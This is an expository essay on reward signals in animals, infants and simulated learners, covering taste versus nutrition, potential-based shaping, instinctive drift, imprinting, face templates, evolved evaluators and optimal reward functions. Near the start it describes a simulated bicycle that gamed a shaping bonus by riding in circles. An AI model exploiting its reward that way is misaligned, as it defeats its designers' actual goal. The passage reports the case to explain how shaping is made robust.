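An animal that had to wait for digestion to reward it would learn slowly, because it would do many other things in the meantime and could not easily tell which action had earned the reward. Dayan simulated an animal that found food on 30 per cent of occasions and received the reward from digestion ten steps after eating. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of the starting situation rose slowly and erratically.

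Taste can help by giving an early guess, but engineers have found that extra rewards meant to guide a learner can backfire. Dayan mentions a simulated bicycle, built by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, that learned to ride in tiny circles. It earned a bonus for moving towards its goal and lost nothing for moving away, so it could collect the bonus repeatedly.

In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues described a way to avoid this, called *potential-based shaping*. The designer assigns each situation a rough guess at its worth, φ. The learner gets credit when φ goes up and has to give it back when φ goes down:

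δ = r + [φ(next) − φ(now)] + V(next) − V(now)

Dayan leaves out the discount factor for simplicity. Riding in a circle now earns nothing, because φ returns to its starting value, so the gains and losses cancel. The guesses speed up learning but do not change the total value the learner finally assigns to a course of action.

Dayan follows the neuroscientist Kent Berridge in separating "liking", the immediate pleasure of a food, from "wanting", its power to attract an animal and make it work for the food. Researchers measure "liking" in animals mainly from movements of the face and mouth, which dopamine hardly affects, while "wanting" depends heavily on dopamine. Dayan proposes that "liking" is a provisional estimate of a food's long-run worth, which signals from the gut later confirm or correct.

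A shortened version of Dayan's simulation shows the correction. An animal reaches a bowl, tastes the food and later digests it. One food is very sweet but has no nutritional value (φ = 2, r = 0), another is bland but nourishing (φ = 0, r = 2), and a third is moderately sweet and as nourishing as its sweetness suggests (φ = 1, r = 1). With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of reaching each bowl changes as follows.

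| Encounter | Sweet but empty | Bland but nourishing | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 1.63 | 0.97 |
| Eventually | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The sweet, empty food has the higher value at first. But the first meal ends with an error of −2, because the credit given for the taste is withdrawn and no nourishment replaces it. Over later meals the learner comes to expect that loss, so the error at the end shrinks towards zero and the value of the bowl falls to zero. If sweetness had been an ordinary reward, the bowl would have stayed worth 2 for as long as it tasted sweet.

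This resembles the behaviour of Tan and colleagues' mice, which abandoned the sweetener but kept their taste for sweet things. But it predicts a more complete loss of interest than experiments show. Beeler, McCutcheon and Cao (2012), in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, found that taste without nutrition still produced a preference and increased consumption, though it reinforced behaviour much less than real sugar did. To Dayan's knowledge, nobody had run the three-flavour comparison on real animals.

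Dayan cites one study in which sugar and the sweetener sucralose released the same amount of dopamine in the ventral striatum. This gives some support to the idea of an early draft, in which taste alone produces the initial credit. Other studies assign the signal from the gut to different branches of the nerve and different dopamine pathways, and Dayan regards the matter as unsettled. The evidence that dopamine can stand in for nourishment is stronger. *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* refers to earlier work in which mice preferred sucralose to sugar only when researchers paired the sucralose with activation of their dopamine neurons.

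The correction works only if the learner connects a result from the gut with the right food. Dayan cites experiments in which animals received nourishing and empty pellets less than two minutes apart and often credited the nourishment to the wrong ones. An animal's pleasure in a taste can also change. Food it eats before falling ill may come to taste unpleasant, even if something else caused the illness. But this pleasure generally changes much less than the drive to seek the taste, so an animal may learn to leave a sweetener alone while still finding it pleasant.

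Dayan also considers a more radical version in which even the gut's signal is provisional. Evolution may have given animals an internal estimate of something like how long they can expect to live, based on their stores of food and water. Rises in that estimate may serve as the rewards for food, which the world itself does not supply. This would fit the glucose look-alike, which triggers the gut's signal without providing any energy. In either version, a fast, crude evaluator starts the learning and a slower, somewhat better one corrects it, but nothing in the system measures survival itself.

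### The raccoon that would not let go

Learned value can also disrupt the behaviour that earned the reward. The American psychologists Keller and Marian Breland trained animals for shows, advertisements and museum displays, and had worked with more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they described several that had learned a task and then began to fail at it.

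They trained a raccoon to pick up a coin and drop it into a metal box for food. With one coin, it was slow to let go and rubbed the coin against the inside of the box before dropping it. When it had to deposit two coins, it rubbed them together for seconds or even minutes and dipped them into the box without releasing them. The rubbing grew worse even though it earned no food. Raccoons rub and wash food in a similar way, which may help them remove the shell from a crayfish.

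Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward. At first they worked eagerly. Over weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coins on the way, push them with its snout and toss them in the air, as pigs do when they look for food. One pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and no longer got enough to eat in a day. Making a pig hungrier made the problem worse. Breland and Breland called this *instinctive drift*.

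Temporal-difference learning explains why the coins became attractive but not why the animals failed to hand them over. With a discount factor of 0.9, twenty extra steps of rooting would reduce the value of the coming meal to about 12 per cent, so a pig that chose its actions by their value would carry the coin straight to the bank.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) thought these cases were closer to Pavlov's experiments, in which dogs salivated at signals of food, than to learning from the results of one's actions. The animals had begun to show food-related behaviour in response to things that predicted food. Dayan also notes that predictions of reward can automatically set off approach or licking, whether or not this helps to get the reward. The coin had become a trigger much like the ethologists' sign stimuli, except that the animal had learned it. As the coin gained value, it also came to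 trigger inborn feeding movements, which interfered with earning the food.

Breland and Breland described what they saw while working as animal trainers. They gave few counts and ran no comparison groups, so their cases cannot show how common the problem is. They did estimate that at least a fifth of the chickens they trained to peck capsules off a slide began dragging the capsules into the cage and hammering them on the floor instead.

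### Processed food

Correction from the gut protects a learner against sweetness without nutrients, but much less against food rich in sugar and fat, because those nutrients do reach the gut. Tan and colleagues note that the average American ate less than 10 pounds of sugar a year in the 1800s and now eats more than 100. They add that artificial sweeteners have done almost nothing to reduce sugar consumption, perhaps because they taste sweet but don't activate the gut's circuit.

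Taste still seems to affect how much mice eat. In *Ablation of TRPM5 in Mice Results in Reduced Body Weight Gain*, female mice were fed a high-fat diet, either alone or with a chocolate ball. Normal mice ate 16 kilocalories a day without the chocolate and 18 with it. Mice lacking the taste protein TRPM5 ate 13 either way, and ate only a third as much chocolate as normal mice. But TRPM5 also has functions outside the tongue, so taste may not explain the whole difference.

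Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health published the best-known human experiment in 2019. Twenty adults lived in a research hospital for four weeks. They spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet, made mostly from industrial ingredients, and two on a minimally processed one, in random order. The meals served were matched for calories, sugar, fat and fibre, and people ate as much as they liked. They ate about 500 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained about 0.9 kilograms, and they lost about as much on the minimally processed one. They rated the two diets as similarly pleasant, so extra "liking" doesn't obviously explain the difference.

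A longer British trial, published in 2025, suggests that the effect depends on which processed foods people eat. Fifty-five adults received eight weeks of minimally processed food and eight weeks of ultra-processed food at home, and both diets followed official healthy-eating advice. They lost about 2 per cent of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1 per cent on the ultra-processed one.

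Dayan doubts that clever combinations of sweet and fatty tastes are the main reason people overeat, and puts more weight on signals from the gut. If that is right, overeating is proxy capture by the slower evaluator as well as by taste. The slower evaluator detects the arrival of certain nutrients, which was a useful guide when food was scarce, but it has no input for the effects of eating too much over many years.

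### Money as a test case

People have used money for only about 3,000 years, too short a time to have evolved an inborn money detector, yet few things motivate them more strongly. In *Money as tool, money as drug*, Lea and Webley (2006) compare two explanations. Under Tool Theory, people want money only for what it will buy. Under Drug Theory, money also acts on motives that evolved for other purposes, without serving those purposes. They extend the word "drug" to saccharin, which acts on the tongue, and to fiction, which affects readers only through what they understand.

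Temporal-difference learning seems at first to support Tool Theory, since money is like the chimpanzee's token but buys many more things. Skinner argued that a token paired with many primary rewards becomes attractive whichever of them a person currently lacks. Lea and Webley classify this as a Drug Theory because Skinner's learner does not need to understand what money is for, though they acknowledge that a cognitive psychologist would call the same token a tool. Their categories do not distinguish a stored value from one worked out by planning, though both come from what money buys.

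Some of their evidence against Tool Theory is therefore weaker than it looks. They cite brain scans in which the prospect of immediate money activated areas linked to immediate reward, although the money was a voucher for an online bookshop and the goods would take days to arrive. But dopamine cells respond to a tone that comes before juice, and a learned value for vouchers would produce the same scan result.

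Other observations are harder to explain by what money can buy. People remembered old British coins as larger than identical coins with new decimal names. When a coin replaced the British pound note in 1983, the press was absurdly hostile, and one experiment found that people spent the coins faster than notes. Young adults in Britain thought money an unsuitable present for their mothers, although a mother could buy what she wanted with it. Gift tokens with a fixed cash value are often more acceptable than cash. People also keep old or foreign currency that they can hardly spend. But Lea and Webley point out that most people lose interest in a currency very quickly when it loses its value, as Tool Theory predicts.

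Simple learning does not explain why a miser keeps valuing money that is never spent. Suppose each day brings no primary reward and leads to another day with the same hoard. With a discount factor of 0.9, the prediction error is 0.9V − V, or −0.1V, so at a learning rate of 0.5 the hoard loses 5 per cent of its value each day. After two weeks it would be worth about half as much to the miser as before. Real misers do not seem to lose interest like this. Planning could keep the value up, since a miser knows that money can be spent, but only if the miser expects to spend it someday or to need it in an emergency.

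Lea and Webley suggest that money keeps some of its appeal because it triggers an inborn motive to trade, which they derive from the exchange of favours between unrelated people, and an inborn pleasure in playing with small objects. The 1947 article in Natural History describes a monkey called Trader, whose trainer was inspired by Wolfe's work. Trader sometimes offered yellow chips that bought nothing, usually after eating plenty of its favourite food. The article explains this as a liking for making a deal for its own sake. A single anecdote cannot rule out simpler explanations, such as a habit of handing over chips.

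In a commentary printed with Lea and Webley's article, the psychiatrist George Ainslie accepted that money has an emotional value beyond its use, but could not see how trade or play would make coins look larger or make people dislike new ones. He thought money was exciting because it is hard to get and, unlike arbitrary prizes, useful, an explanation that requires no particular instinct. Another commentary, *Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors* (2006), called the distinction between tools and drugs too loose to reveal much about money. Lea and Webley have not shown which inborn motives money engages, if any. But they are right that if people want money for more than its uses, a complete theory would need some further source of reward.

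The wish for respect raises the same difficulty. Some of its appeal may come by association, as money's does, but in the equation only r adds new reward, while V passes on reward from elsewhere. If respect stopped leading to anything else that a child's evaluators score, its learned value would eventually fade, as a token's would if the machine it worked in were empty. Respect could be rewarding in its own right only if an inborn reward were grounded in the learned concept. Byrnes tries to explain how that could happen, using learned circuits called short-term predictors.

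## Faces, smiles and imprinting: a rough template that trains a better one, 1958 to 2020s

A newly hatched chick has a simpler version of the same problem. It needs to stay close to its mother, but its genes cannot contain a picture of one particular hen. Chicks and ducklings solve this through *filial imprinting*, in which a young bird becomes attached to a conspicuous object it sees soon after hatching, follows it, and avoids unfamiliar objects. In a laboratory, chicks will imprint on almost any moving object larger than a matchbox, but in natural conditions they nearly always imprint on their mother. The Cambridge neuroscientist Gabriel Horn and his colleagues explained the difference by showing that chicks have two separate systems, one that directs attention and one that learns.

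### Two systems in the chick

The learning system depends on a small region of the forebrain, the intermediate and medial mesopallium, or IMM. McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, reports that chicks do not imprint if researchers remove this region from both sides of the brain before training. In another experiment, researchers stimulated the region with either 1.5 or 4.5 electrical pulses a second, for five hours in all. The chicks later approached a light that flashed at the rate they had received.

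Horn and McCabe found signs of the other system in 1984, when they compared several lesion experiments. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) recounts that damage to the IMM eliminated a learned preference for a coloured box or cylinder. But it only weakened the preference of chicks trained on a stuffed jungle fowl, which resembles the wild ancestor of the domestic hen. Something outside the region was attracting the chicks to the fowl.

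An experiment from 1985, which Bolhuis (1991), in *Mechanisms of avian imprinting*, describes, separated the two influences without surgery. Day-old chicks saw a rotating red box, a rotating stuffed fowl or only white light. Either 2 or 24 hours later they could approach the box or the fowl, and their score was the percentage of their approach activity directed at the fowl. The results fit a simple sum:

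score = Y + k

Y is the score of chicks that saw only white light, and k is the effect of training, which is positive for the fowl and negative for the box. Between the two tests, k stayed the same but Y rose. With invented figures, if Y rose from 50 to 65 and k was −25, the score of box-trained chicks would rise from 25 to 40. Their preference would have shifted towards the fowl, although they had not seen one during training. Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn (1992) confirmed in *Predispositions and learning* that this shift occurs even in chicks trained on the box.

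Chicks raised in the dark also show the inborn preference, but only if something disturbs them. Two hours in a running wheel is enough, and the preference emerges about a day later. To find out what the chicks were responding to, Mark Johnson and Horn offered them an intact stuffed fowl alongside increasingly jumbled versions. The chicks preferred the intact bird only when the alternative had no recognisable fowl features left, such as a box covered in small scraps of fowl skin. A head and neck alone attracted them as much as the whole bird, as did a stuffed duck and even a stuffed polecat, a predator. Chicks also have inborn preferences for things that start moving by themselves or change speed, according to McCabe's 2019 review.

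*Embryonic Exposure to Valproic Acid Impairs Social Predispositions of Newly-Hatched Chicks* reports that valproic acid, an epilepsy drug, impaired chicks' inborn preferences when injected into eggs, but the chicks still imprinted on artificial objects as well as untreated ones did. Damage to the IMM has the opposite effect, impairing learning but leaving the inborn preference intact.

Chicks that had already developed a preference for the fowl could still learn to prefer a red box, so the inborn preference does not stop the IMM from storing other things. The simplest explanation is that the inborn system makes the chick approach hen-like things, and the IMM learns whatever the chick then spends time looking at.

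The inborn preference still influences the chick after imprinting. In one experiment, chicks trained on the box changed their preference considerably after a day with the fowl, while chicks trained on the fowl hardly changed after a day with the box. In another, chicks that had lived with a toy windmill later became attached to a moving cup, but chicks that had lived with a live hen did not. An attachment to a box or a toy is therefore easier to undo than an attachment to a hen. This gives chicks some protection against proxy capture that Gwynne and Rentz's beetles lacked.

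Chicks also learn to press a pedal when the only result is that they see an attractive object. They can learn this even with a damaged IMM, so the sight of the object can be rewarding without the memory that imprinting normally creates. It is less clear whether imprinting itself is learning from reward. The psychologist Howard Hoffman and his colleagues proposed that movement is the primary reward, and that an object's colour and shape gain value by association with it. In their experiments, ducklings gave distress calls at a stationary object until they had seen it move. But birds can also imprint on objects that never move. Bolhuis also points out that if the sight of the object is itself the reward, experimenters cannot present the object without the reward to see whether the attachment fades.

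### From chicks to newborn babies

Johnson and the psychologist John Morton extended this account to people in *CONSPEC and CONLERN* (Morton and Johnson, 1991). They used CONSPEC for inborn information about how members of an animal's own species look, and CONLERN for the system that learns about particular individuals. They suggested that the human CONSPEC might be as crude as three dark blobs in the positions of two eyes and a mouth.

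They started from a neglected 1975 study in which Carolyn Goren, Merrill Sarty and Paul Wu moved head-shaped boards in front of newborns with a median age of nine minutes. The babies followed a drawn face further than a scrambled one. Johnson, Morton and their colleagues repeated the experiment with 24 babies who were 37 minutes old on average. The experimenter could not see which pattern she was holding up. The babies' eyes followed the face through 48 degrees, the scrambled face through 40 and a blank head through 21.

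Most psychologists had ignored the 1975 study because one-month-olds show no such preference with still pictures. Johnson and Morton's group also confirmed this, finding that five-week-olds looked equally long at a face and at three other patterns. At ten weeks, babies looked longest at the face. By 19 weeks they looked at it least, but they preferred it again when its features moved, so perhaps a still drawing had become dull.

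The researchers then put babies in a slowly rotating chair, so they had to keep turning their heads to see the picture. Five-week-olds now followed the face further than the other patterns, but ten-week-olds did not. The ten-week-olds' preference for the face should have appeared in this test too if a single ability had faded and returned, or if the chair were simply the more sensitive test. Morton and Johnson concluded that the two tests measured two different mechanisms.

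On their account, CONSPEC depends on older structures beneath the cortex and turns a baby towards faces at the edge of its vision. It loses influence in the second month, as the visual cortex takes control of where the baby looks. By then the cortex has had weeks of practice with faces. CONLERN may be ordinary perceptual learning that comes to specialise in faces because CONSPEC has kept them in view.

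Some of the evidence fits less well. In a test of 41 newborns, the babies followed a drawn face further than three squares in an upside-down face arrangement. A template of three blobs predicts that they would also follow the squares further when the arrangement was the right way up, but they did not reliably do so. Another group found that babies less than two days old, on average, looked at their own mother's face about 60 per cent of the time rather than at a similar-looking stranger's. Some learning about individuals therefore seems to begin long before the second month, although Morton and Johnson suspected that these babies were using the hairstyle or the outline of the head. A face is also not the strongest possible stimulus, since a checkerboard designed to suit a newborn's eyesight made babies turn much more than the drawn face did.

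### A coarse route beneath the cortex

*The two-process theory of face processing* (Johnson, Senju and Tomalski, 2014) reviewed two decades of later work on the proposed pathway. The pathway runs from the retina to the superior colliculus, the midbrain structure that Byrnes associates with a mouse's escape from birds. It then passes through the pulvinar, a relay deep in the brain, to the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. It carries movement and coarse patterns of light and dark, but little fine detail or colour.

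Scanning the brains of healthy newborns while they look at faces has not been practical, so the evidence from them is indirect. In one experiment, each baby wore a patch over one eye. The outer half of the uncovered eye's view feeds mainly the route through the midbrain, and the half nearer the nose feeds mainly the cortex. The babies preferred face-like patterns only when the patterns appeared in the outer half.

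The route also seems to remain active in adults. Their eyes can jump to a face in a photograph within 100 to 110 milliseconds, which is apparently too fast for the cortical face areas to be guiding them. In monkeys, a few cells in the pulvinar respond to face-like patterns in less than 50 milliseconds. Luiz Pessoa and Ralph Adolphs argue that the ordinary route through the cortex can explain fast responses to emotional faces. Other critics doubt that primates have a working visual route from the colliculus to the amygdala. The account of newborns depends less on this link, because the colliculus can turn the eyes and head without the amygdala.

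Yoichi Sugita's experiments with macaques show how the two parts could work together. Sugita raised monkeys without letting them see any faces. They still preferred faces to objects, but did not prefer monkey faces to human ones. Some then saw only human faces for a month and became much better at telling people apart than at telling monkeys apart. The reverse happened for those that saw only monkey faces. A rough preference for faces was enough to start the learning, and experience determined which faces the monkeys learned to tell apart. Byrnes and the AI writer Jacob Cannell later used crude detectors of this kind in their accounts of how social drives become attached to their targets.

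### Does the template have to resemble a face?

A face has more high-contrast features in its upper half than in its lower half, and newborns might simply like top-heavy patterns. Turati, Simion and colleagues (2002) tested this in *Newborns’ Preference for Faces*, using three black squares inside a white head shape. They showed the patterns in pairs to babies one to four days old, with 15 or 16 babies in each experiment.

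| First pattern | Second pattern | Mean looking time |
|---|---|---|
| Two squares above one, not face-like | One square above two, not face-like | 53.9 s against 37.6 s |
| Face arrangement | Two squares above one, not face-like | 41.1 s against 34.7 s (no reliable difference) |
| Upside-down face arrangement, high in the head | Face arrangement, low in the head | 44.2 s against 22.9 s |

In the third experiment the babies looked almost twice as long at the pattern that was less like a face. Turati and colleagues concluded that the position of the squares mattered more than whether they formed a face. They acknowledged that a very loose face template could also explain the second result, and that the babies had already seen real faces, which could have taught them to like top-heavy patterns. This last point applies much less to babies tested within minutes of birth.

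Johnson and colleagues reply that a liking for top-heavy patterns cannot be the whole explanation. Newborns prefer an upright face when its features are dark on a light background, but not when researchers reverse the contrast. Real eyes and mouths are usually darker than the skin around them because they are set back in the face and light tends to come from above. The outline around the features also affects the preference. But Johnson and colleagues no longer insist on three blobs, and accept that the best stimulus might be a raised surface with more dark areas in its upper half.

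If Turati and colleagues are right, CONSPEC is even cruder than Morton and Johnson supposed. It could still direct a newborn's attention to faces, because the top-heavy things that come close to a newborn and move are mostly faces. The cortex learns from what the baby usually sees, so it can learn about faces even though other top-heavy patterns could also activate the detector.

### One motion cue that teaches two concepts

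In 2012, Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman showed with a computer program that a cue can be useful for learning a concept without resembling it. Their paper, *From simple innate biases to complex concepts*, is about recognising hands and working out where someone is looking. Infants learn to do both early, but they were difficult tasks for computer vision at the time. Hands change shape constantly and take up little of most scenes, so a program that only looked for common patterns in video would tend to miss them.

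The researchers gave the program a built-in detector for what they called *mover* events, in which a moving patch of the image reaches a stationary patch and makes it move or change. The detector contained no description of a hand, but in videos of people handling things, the moving patch was often a hand, so the program could use such patches as its first examples of hands.

The program then learned to find hands in two ways, from their appearance and from the surrounding body, since an arm usually leads to a hand. Each method helped train the other. When the program used the position of an arm to find a hand in an unfamiliar pose, it added that pose to its examples. It eventually recognised hands that were not moving anything.

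The program also learned about gaze from these mover events. People usually look at an object as they take hold of it, so the direction from the face to the point of contact gave a rough label for where the person was looking. After many such examples, the program could estimate gaze direction from the face alone. Mover events worked better as a teaching signal than the other cues the researchers tried.

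The cue could sometimes be wrong, because occasional errors, such as a rolling ball that knocks over a cup, do not form a consistent pattern as hands do. However, the program learned only to recognise hands and gaze, and nothing in it made either desirable. A child who wants approval must have some source of reward as well as the ability to recognise people.

### Are smiles a primary reward?

A smile is an obvious candidate for that reward, and Bill Hibbard later proposed human smiles as a source of reward for AI. Two early experiments tested whether adults' smiles and attention could change babies' behavior.

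In *Extinction of the Smiling Response in Infants*, Brackbill (1958) studied eight babies about four months old. When a baby smiled, the experimenter responded by smiling back, talking to the baby, picking it up and patting it. This made the babies smile more often. After the experimenter stopped responding, babies who had received a response only some of the time kept smiling longer than those who had received one every time. Animals often show the same pattern with rewards such as food.

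In 1959, Harriet Rheingold, Jacob Gewirtz and Helen Ross studied 21 three-month-olds living in an institution. For two days an experimenter leaned over each cot with a blank face and counted the baby's sounds. For the next two days she answered each sound with a smile, clucking and a light touch on the stomach. The rate of sounds nearly doubled, then fell back towards its original level when she stopped responding. Berndt's thesis cites both experiments for the observation that babies also began to fuss and cry when adults looked at them without responding.

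Neither experiment isolated the smile, since it always came with a voice and touch. By three or four months, a smiling face has also come before many feeds and cuddles, so it could have acquired a learned value as Wolfe's poker chips did. The adults' responses may not even have acted as rewards. In 1963 Paul Weisberg found that babies made more sounds only when the adult's attention depended on their sounds, as expected if attention is a reward. But in 1975 Kathleen Bloom and Anita Esposito found that attention given regardless of what the babies did increased their sounds just as much, so it may have just made them livelier.

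Brain imaging has linked smiles to reward circuits. In 2003, John O'Doherty and colleagues found that attractive faces activated part of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in judging rewards, and that a smile strengthened the response. In 2008, Lane Strathearn and colleagues scanned 28 first-time mothers and found that their own baby's smiling face activated areas associated with dopamine. Yasuyo Minagawa-Kawai's team in Japan reported in 2009 that babies about a year old showed a response over the orbitofrontal cortex to their own mother's smile.

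These scans have the same weakness as the scans of people expecting vouchers. They show that a smile has value to the person seeing it, but not whether that value is inborn or learned. The adults had decades of experience with smiles and the babies had about a year. Nobody has shown that a smile rewards a baby who has not yet learned what usually follows it.

### Growing up without seeing a smile

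If the sight of smiles were the main source of the wish for approval, people born blind should lack it. In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychoanalyst Selma Fraiberg followed a small group of blind babies at home. They began to smile at their mother's voice at about the usual age, though less reliably than sighted babies smile at a face. Bouncing and tickling got them to smile more reliably than a voice did. The babies also became attached to their mothers and were wary of strangers.

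Adults who have never seen a smile also use smiles socially. David Matsumoto and Bob Willingham compared photographs of judo athletes at the 2004 Olympic and Paralympic Games. Athletes born blind made much the same expressions after winning or losing as sighted athletes did, including polite smiles from some who had just lost a final. This mainly shows that people can produce smiles without having seen them, and is only indirect evidence that the athletes cared what others thought.

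Blindness does make early social development harder. Peter Hobson and his colleagues found that a substantial minority of children born blind met the criteria for autism. But when Hobson and Tony Lee reassessed nine blind children who had met the criteria about eight years earlier, only one still did, compared with all the sighted children in the comparison group. This suggests that many of the blind children had reached ordinary social understanding, but more slowly.

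Tone of voice could also have helped them. *Approval and disapproval* (1993) describes five experiments in which 120 five-month-olds heard recordings of approving and disapproving speech. The babies smiled more at approval in English and in unfamiliar German and Italian, though not in Japanese. The differences were small, and five months is long enough for some learning. But the babies could not have understood the foreign words, so they must have been responding to tone of voice.

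The evidence from blindness therefore shows that children can come to want approval without seeing smiles, though smiles may still be one source of that wish among several. A sighted baby may have inborn rewards for a smile, a warm voice, a gentle touch and a quick response, and if one were missing, the child would still learn from the others. Each of these cues can occur when nobody thinks well of the child, as when a tired parent smiles out of habit.

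## Evolved reward functions and the dispute over smiling faces, 1991 to 2014

Natural selection shaped a baby's inborn rewards, whatever exactly they are, and nobody can rerun that history to see how it happened. In 1991 the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman published a small simulation of a similar process, in which evolution set the evaluator and agents learned from its rewards.

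### An artificial world with inherited evaluators

*Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes the simulation. Animals, called agents, moved around a grid of food, predators and hiding places, and had to eat to stay alive. An agent with enough stored energy could reproduce by copying its genes, with some mutations, or by combining them with a neighbour's. Ackley and Littman did not score the agents, so genes became more common only if the agents that carried them lived long enough to reproduce.

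Each agent had two small neural networks. The *evaluation network* rated the agent's current state, including what it could see and how much energy it had, with a single number for how good that state was. The agent's genes fixed this network for life. The *action network* determined the next move, and the genes set only its starting weights. After each move, the agent compared its new evaluation with the previous one. Learning then made that move more likely in similar circumstances if the number had gone up, and less likely if it had gone down.

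In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt this world as open-source software. In their version, an agent's signal for a plant is 1 when the plant is in the next square and falls steadily to 0.5 at four squares, the limit of the agent's vision. If an agent inherits an evaluation network that outputs this signal unchanged, a step from three squares away to two raises the evaluation from 0.67 to 0.83, so the agent learns to approach plants. An agent that inherits the same network with its sign reversed learns to avoid plants and starves. Selection therefore favours the first evaluator, although neither contains any instructions for reaching food.

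Ackley and Littman compared populations that both learned and evolved with populations that did only one or the other. Those that did both survived longest on average, followed closely by those that only learned. Those that only evolved died out much sooner. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo point out that Ackley and Littman reported few of their settings and no statistical tests. In the new version, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials for each kind of population and stopped any trial that reached 2,000 steps. They also tried a second design that replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules. The table gives the average number of steps a population survived.

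| Population | Neural networks | If-then rules |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |

The order matches that in the original study. With neural networks, adding evolution to learning gained only about 6 per cent, less than switching to rules did. Neural populations that only evolved did worse than agents that moved at random, which lasted 864 steps. That may be because selection had only 2,000 steps to work, whereas Ackley and Littman followed some populations for more than three million. Neither study isolates the benefit of a good evaluator, because evolution can also improve the behaviour an agent is born with.

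Mitchell and Forrest report that early in the longer runs, the genes for rating nearby food as good hardly varied between agents, while the starting weights of the action networks varied more. Later the pattern reversed. At first every agent had to learn to approach food, so an agent with a faulty rating of food would learn the wrong thing. Over time, some agents began to approach food from birth. Once their genes had spread, a faulty evaluator did little harm, so mutations in it could accumulate.

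The *Baldwin effect* is the gradual replacement of a learned skill by an inborn one. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan had demonstrated it in 1987 with simulated networks that had 20 on-off connections and worked only when all 20 were set correctly. If genes fix all 20 at random, the chance of getting them right is about one in a million. But a network with ten connections correctly fixed and ten left open to learning has only 1,024 combinations to try. With 1,000 random guesses, it has about a 62 per cent chance of finding the right one, so selection can favour it even though its genes set only half the connections.

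Ackley and Littman used the term *shielding* to describe how good inborn behaviour protects a bad evaluator from selection. On this account, an evaluator stays accurate only while survival depends on what the learner learns from it. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) reported a consistent result from a later simulation, in which evolved rewards were less stable for less important foods than for ordinary food. Mitchell and Forrest cautioned in 1993 that nobody had fully analysed shielding in Ackley and Littman's simulated world or measured its strength.

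### The best reward for a given learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, supplied the theory that Ackley and Littman's work had lacked. They start from a learner, a set of environments it might be born into, and a measure of fitness, F. Each candidate reward function, r, gives the learner a primary reward in each state. The learner then lives out its life in an environment drawn at random, learning from those rewards, and its complete history, h, has a fitness of F(h). The *optimal reward function* is the one with the highest average fitness:

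r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

This definition does not require r* to resemble F. To see whether it would, Singh and colleagues built a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Walls divided the grid into parts, and the agent could move between them only through gaps. Eating satisfied the agent for one step and added one point of fitness. Drinking added none, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The agent lived for 75,000 steps and learned by Q-learning, a relative of temporal-difference learning that stores a value for each action in each situation.

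The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on whether the agent was hungry or thirsty. This one produced the highest fitness:

| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry but thirsty | 1.0 |
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 0.5 |

The agent spent nearly all its time hungry, so the first two rows mattered most. In those rows, thirst lowered the reward by 0.04 a step, although water did not directly contribute to fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based on eating alone also penalised thirst. A function that gave a positive reward for eating and zero for everything else did very badly.

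Given unlimited experience, Q-learning should learn to seek water without the thirst penalty, because drinking leads to eating. The penalty helps because the agent's life is finite and it would otherwise have to discover this connection by chance. The penalty also has to be small, since agents with larger penalties were thirsty less often but ate too little. Unlike the credits in potential-based shaping, these rewards do not cancel out, so if the penalty is too large, avoiding thirst becomes a goal in its own right.

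The food and water stayed in the same corners throughout one agent's life but were in different corners for different agents. Reward functions that captured the constant need for water did well, and each agent learned the route between its own two corners. Genes could likewise supply thirst while the brain learns the path to the pond.

In a second experiment, the agent had to open boxes to get food. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function still made a half-open box slightly less unpleasant than the agent's usual hungry state, so agents kept opening empty boxes and had learned how by the time food appeared. An observer would probably call this play. Singh and colleagues regard rewards for play and curiosity as primary rewards like any other, which evolution preserved because they eventually improved fitness.

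### Why a better learner needs less help

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that an exact copy of the designer's real goal is the safest reward only for a learner without limits. A limited learner will often fail to find the behaviour that would earn that reward, and a different reward can lead it to that behaviour.

Their simulated bird hunted worms in three dead-end corridors. Whenever it ate a worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two. The bird planned by looking a fixed number of steps ahead, and a worm could be up to eight steps away. A bird that looked five steps ahead would often foresee no reward in any direction and choose at random. Sorg and colleagues therefore added a reward for moves that the bird had not made recently:

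reward = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last made that move from that square. A move last made one step ago gets no bonus, while one last made ten steps ago gets a bonus of 0.9b. The designer still wants to maximise the number of worms eaten, which corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0.

The researchers searched for the best a and b separately for each planning depth. At a depth of zero the rewards made no difference, because the bird did not plan. At intermediate depths the extra reward helped a great deal, and in some cases it was worth at least two more steps of planning. At eight steps the advantage disappeared, because the bird could always see how to reach the worm and no other reward could improve on the designer's own goal.

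The effect was larger when the bird could plan without limit but could not see the worm until it was on the same square.

| Bird | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Plans, with a reward only for worms | 0.009 |
| Plans, with a reward for worms and neglected moves | 74.5 |
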